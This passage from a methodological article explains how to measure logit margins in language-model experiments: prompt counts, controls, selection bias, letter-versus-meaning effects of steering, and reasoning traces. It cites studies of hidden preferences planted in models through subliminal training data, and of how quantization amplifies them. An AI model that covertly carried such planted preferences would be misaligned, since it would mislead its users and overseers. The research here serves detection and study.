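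| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Average: 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Multiplying every margin by a constant greater than 1 and adding a positive constant to every margin can both raise the average, but multiplication also makes negative margins more negative, so the model favors its wrong answers more strongly. On a plot of the new margins against the old ones, multiplication gives a straight line through the origin, while addition gives a line of slope 1 that crosses the vertical axis above zero.

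Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, offers another check. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) used it on versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had a hidden preference for pandas, acquired by training on number sequences written by a copy of the model prompted to prefer them. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits with a method called HQQ made "panda" a more probable answer to questions about favourite animals. It also lowered entropy on these questions by 0.22 nats in the panda models, but by only 0.05 to 0.08 nats in models without the preference, so most of the effect was specific to the preference rather than a general sharpening of the model's answers.

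### A few extreme prompts

One prompt can outweigh many others in an average margin. If an intervention lowers nine margins by 0.1 and raises a tenth by 5, the average rises by 0.41, while the median change is −0.1. But the median can miss a large effect on a minority of prompts, so it is best to report both the average and the median, or to plot all the changes.

Li warns that margins between whole responses are prone to extreme values, because length, rare tokens and very improbable strings all affect them. The same paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many prompts are enough. If all margins lie in a range of width R, an average over K independent prompts is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ when

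K ≥ (R² / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

If margins vary over a range of 2 nats, 738 prompts are enough to estimate the average margin to within 0.1 nats at 95 per cent confidence. The number of prompts grows with the square of the range, so a range of 20 nats requires about 73,800. At the same confidence, 738 prompts are also enough to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which the margins sit at the two ends of the range. Most real margins are closer together. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,500 prompts for the same precision. Clipping extreme margins also reduces the number of prompts needed, but the result is the average of the clipped margins, which may differ from the true average.

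Measuring a change takes far fewer prompts than these figures imply if the experimenter runs both versions of the model on the same prompts and subtracts the margins prompt by prompt. A prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so most of the variation between prompts cancels. Suppose the margins have a standard deviation of 3 nats in both versions, with a correlation of 0.99. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.42 nats, and about 70 prompts are enough to measure the average change to within 0.1 nats. With separate prompts for the two versions, each version would need about 6,900.

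A bootstrap gives an interval for the average change without assuming a bell curve. One draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping each prompt's two margins together. One repeats this a few thousand times and computes the average change each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of those averages. If several prompts are variants of one question, one should draw whole questions rather than single prompts, because the variants aren't independent evidence.

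### Would a random change do the same?

Even a precise average doesn't show that an effect is specific to the intervention, because almost any disturbance moves the margins. The usual control is a random intervention of the same size. Masud and Shefa added random noise to the panda models' weights, with the same overall size in each layer as HQQ's rounding errors. HQQ had raised the probability of "panda" by 12 to 16 percentage points. The noise lowered it by 1 or 2 points in the first draw, 6 to 9 in the second and 20 to 22 in the third, so the size of the errors can't explain the rise. A single random control isn't enough, because the draws varied so much that the first alone would have made noise of this size look nearly harmless.

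### Keeping only the right answers

Many experiments keep only the prompts that the unaltered model answers correctly. This biases the average change in margin downwards whenever an intervention reshuffles the margins, even partly.

Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with an average of μ, and an intervention moves individual margins without changing the curve's average or width. If ρ is the correlation between the old and new margins, prompts that started at m change on average by

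−(1 − ρ)(m − μ)

Because of regression to the mean, margins that start above the average tend to fall and those that start below it tend to rise. In the earlier model, with an average margin of 2, a standard deviation of 3, an accuracy of 75 per cent and ρ = 0.9, the prompts the model first got right have an average margin of 3.28 and lose 0.13 on average. The prompts it first got wrong have an average margin of −1.80 and gain 0.38 on average. The average change over all prompts is zero, but someone who kept only the prompts the model first got right would report that the intervention did harm.

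Shreyas and colleagues used this filter on their medical models. The bias was probably small for single columns, because flattening a random column hardly changed MedGemma's average margin. A random control reveals the bias only if it disturbs the margins about as much as the real intervention does.

Keeping only the questions a model first answers correctly can also hide effects on the questions it gets wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied four ways of training models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They measured how often wrong hints changed answers that were first right, and how often correct hints fixed answers that were first wrong. All four methods made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost at least as much influence. In Gemma,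 the drop for correct hints was 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop for wrong ones. A test limited to questions first answered correctly would have shown only the benefit. The simplest remedy is to measure all the prompts and report the two groups separately.

### Letters or meanings?

When the candidates are option letters, a higher margin for the right letter may mean only that the model now favours that letter. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that one of their trained Gemma models chose D on 54 per cent of questions without a hint. Such a model seems to resist every hint that names another letter, even if it never checks whether the hint is right.

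*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering vectors change a model's judgment or only the letter it picks. The prompts describe behaviour that is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation. The researchers used these prompts to build vectors meant to move the model's judgment from one category to another, such as from taboo to expected, then froze the vectors and gave the letters new meanings. If A now stands for expected, a vector that changes the judgment should favour A, while one that only promotes a letter should still favour C.

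For each assignment of letters, they measured two changes in the margin. One follows the letters used to build the vector, and the other follows the meanings. These are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in nats, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Change by original letter | Change by meaning |
|---|---|---|
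| Taboo, normal, expected (as when building the vector) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In every row except the top one, the effect follows the original letters much more than the meanings, and in two of those rows the vectors pushed the model away from the intended judgment. A reader who saw only the top row would think the vectors gave excellent control over the model's moral judgment. The change by meaning is largest where "taboo" kept the letter A, probably because pushing the model away from A still pushed it away from "taboo".

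An option's position in the list doesn't explain the result. Gao and colleagues also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and put the options in every order. The vectors still affected the counterpart of the original letter, such as Z for C, more than the option in the original row, although less strongly than with A, B and C. Poor understanding of the reassigned letters doesn't explain the result either, because the pattern remained on items that the unsteered models answered correctly under all six assignments.

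A component with only 15 per cent of the vectors' squared length produced 96 per cent of the effect on the original letters. It lay in the directions that most affect the gaps between the letters' logits. Vectors taken from the model's state before it had read the options had almost no effect of this kind.

The finding doesn't hold everywhere. In the test that varied letters and order together, Qwen's answers followed the meanings more than the letters, as did the four models' answers on average for another set of moral judgments. Shih and colleagues also found that only part of their steering effect was tied to particular answer labels. An experimenter therefore has to check each case by reassigning the letters after building the vector and seeing which effect remains. Gao and colleagues compare margins only within one answer format, because margins for letters and written-out answers are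 on different scales.

### What does the model write?

A margin compares two answers that the tester supplied, and the model may write neither. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the answer the model went on to write. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4 per cent of questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.2 per cent for the 70B version. The 7B model scored 41.0 per cent on its written answers and 34.9 per cent on its first-token choices. Chat models may begin with a word such as "Sure", or refuse to answer, and the letter probabilities at that position are then a poor guide to the eventual answer.

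These models are old, but the problem persists. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token disagreed with the written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports agreement on about 99 per cent or more of answers from two early-stage versions of OLMo-2. In *Macaron* (2026), a test of reasoning across languages and cultures, scoring and written answers gave similar accuracy for most open models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 54.2 per cent with scoring and 38.8 per cent with written answers on the English multiple-choice questions. Agreement depends on the model and the prompt, so it needs checking for each experiment.

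*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring can fail without any visible sign. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3-4B started by answering the quoted question instead. A letter was the most probable next token in 118 of 120 cases, and the five numbers had a median combined probability of about 10^−15. One can still rank the five numbers by probability, but forecasts calculated this way predicted readers' success no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.49 over three Qwen3 models. Beginning the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62.

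Some researchers recommend checking the options' combined probability and the most probable token over the whole vocabulary. Neither check requires another run of the model. But a margin can still be informative when the combined probability is low. In another test, models judged whether their own answers were true, at a position where "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most one in ten million. The probability of "True" alone was no better than chance at identifying right answers on MMLU, and worse than chance on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Its share of the pair's combined probability, which depends only on the margin between the two words, had an AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA. Comparing the two words evidently removed much of what had made the raw probability unreliable. A margin between improbable options therefore has to be tested against known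 answers to find out whether it is informative.

A margin between two bare statements is a poor substitute for a margin between two answers to a question. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned the options of multiple-choice questions into separate statements and checked whether models gave the true one the highest probability per token. They compared this with the models' written answers to the original questions, using 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. Accuracy on the statements improved only slowly with size, while accuracy on the questions started lower in many small models and rose steeply. When the options were scored after the question, which is the usual method, accuracy followed the same pattern as for the written answers.

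### Shifts too small to see

Even where the scored and written answers agree, a real change in the margin may be too small to notice in what the model writes. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts steering as effective if it moves the logit difference by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but states that the shift needed to change the output is uncertain and probably depends on the task. A shift of 0.2 changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of 1.22. If the model always writes its most probable answer, a shift of this size changes the written answer only where the margin was within 0.2 of zero.

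Models often sample their answers instead, so less probable answers also appear. A model that names Canberra or Sydney at odds of 5:3 will name Sydney three times in eight. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the margin was negative. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) demonstrates this with false answers sampled from a model that gives the true answer a higher probability. Even a small shift in the margin slightly changes how often each answer is sampled, but detecting that change can take thousands of answers.

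Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one model's preference for an animal can reach another model through scores alone. A small student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model that preferred a particular animal, such as elephants, scored each list, and training made the student more likely to write high-scoring lists. The student never saw the animal's name. Kim and Choi measured the margin between the names of two animals before and after training.

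Training moves this margin for many reasons besides the judge's preference, so one study paired every run with another from the same starting point whose judge preferred the other animal. The movement common to both runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the signal, so the signal would have been hard to find in single runs.

In 18 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair, the margin shifted clearly towards the judge's animal. The researchers examined sampled answers in twelve combinations and found a change in only two, one of which was not among the 18. Even those two changes are doubtful, because neither is statistically significant after correction for the twelve tests.

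One reason is that the shifts can be small. In the paper's example, the odds between the two animal names differ by a factor of 1.07 between paired runs. A student that named each animal half the time would, after such a shift, name one of them about 52 per cent of the time. Detecting that difference would take roughly 6,000 answers from each run.

Kim and Choi point out that a margin can also mislead because a shift can affect one form of a name and not another. In one setting, the pair sloth and lemur had twice the margin shift of warbler and slug, but the students' choices didn't change. The shift had reached the capitalised singular, which the student uses in direct answers, for warbler and slug but not for sloth and lemur. An experimenter should therefore measure the margin on the exact form that the model writes.

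Shifts in the margin can still matter. When Kim and Choi used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the margin shifted in seven of twelve combinations, and in four of those seven the effect also appeared in tests of the student's answers.

### When two gaps disagree

The panda models show that a preference can grow on one scale while it shrinks on another. Masud and Shefa measured the preference as the probability of "panda" in a panda model minus the average in control models that they had trained on neutral number sequences. This compares one answer between two models, whereas a margin compares two answers in one model, but the choice between probabilities and logarithms is the same. The last column, calculated from their average probabilities, gives the logarithm of the ratio. The figures are for one of their two panda models:

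| Version | "Panda" in controls | "Panda" in panda model | Gap in probability | Gap in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 17.3% | 53.1% | 35.8 points | 1.12 |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9% | 44.0 points | 1.28 |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9% | 9.8 points | 0.43 |
| HQQ's 4-bit errors with signs reversed | 11.8% | 44.0% | 32.2 points | 1.32 |
| 3-bit, HQQ | 2.0% | 12.7% | 10.7 points | 1.85 |

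On both scales, HQQ strengthens the preference at 4 bits, while NF4, another quantization method, weakens it. In the last two rows, the gap in probability shrinks while the gap in logarithms grows. At 3 bits the answer is rare in all the models, and the gap in logarithms depends on the ratio between two small probabilities. Compression to 3 bits also damaged the models' answers in general, so the large gap in logarithms doesn't mean that the models would answer "panda" more often.

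Masud and Shefa therefore call a preference amplified only if the probability gap has grown by at least 15 per cent and the log-probability gap by at least 10 per cent in both panda models. They also sampled 1,000 answers from each model in each condition to check that the probabilities matched what the models wrote.

### Before, during and after reasoning

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, so the margin depends on how much of the trace the model has written when the margin is measured. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) let five open models finish their traces, then cut each trace off after every tenth of its length, made the model answer immediately, and measured the answer probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models' accuracy was between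 31 and 42 per cent with no trace and between 49 and 73 per cent with the full one.

Before or partway through the reasoning trace, the margin shows which answer the model would favour if it had to respond at that point. For many questions, the answer it favours before the trace isn't the one it eventually gives. The margin doesn't always rise with reasoning, since 7 to 11 per cent of GPQA questions went from right with no trace to wrong with the full one.

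When measured after a reasoning trace, the margin reflects the model's preference given that particular trace. The trace has often already stated a conclusion, so the margin may largely reflect whether the model repeats it. A large margin is weak evidence that the answer is right. Ballon and colleagues found that the models became more confident in both right and wrong answers as the trace went on, and on MMLU-Pro the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers mostly shrank.

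The format of a trace can also distort the answer. Qwen3-8B often put a command for drawing a box around the answer in its traces, which biased the model towards "A" and lowered its accuracy at the very end. To check that the content of the traces mattered, the researchers replaced them with other text of the same length. The original traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. A trace from another question changed it by −18 to +3 points, and the original tokens in random order raised it by at most 11.

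Letting a model reason before reading its probabilities can make the measurement worse. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compared probabilities read directly with probabilities read after the model had written a rationale. The direct reading ranked real outcomes 3.0 to 13.7 points better in models tuned to predict behaviour, but 2.2 points worse in an untuned model.

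A model also writes a different trace each time. Suppose three-quarters of its traces lead to odds of 99 to 1 for Canberra over Sydney, and the rest to odds of 99 to 1 for Sydney. The margin after a single trace is then either 4.60 or −4.60, and the average margin is 2.30. But the model answers Canberra only 74.5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.07. Calculating this figure requires averaging the probabilities over many traces before taking logarithms.

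Anyone who alters a reasoning model also has to choose between keeping the original trace and letting the altered model write a new one. Keeping the original isolates the effect on the final step, where the model turns its reasoning into an answer, but misses any effect on the reasoning itself. A new trace includes both effects but adds the randomness of sampling, so each prompt needs several traces from both versions of the model.
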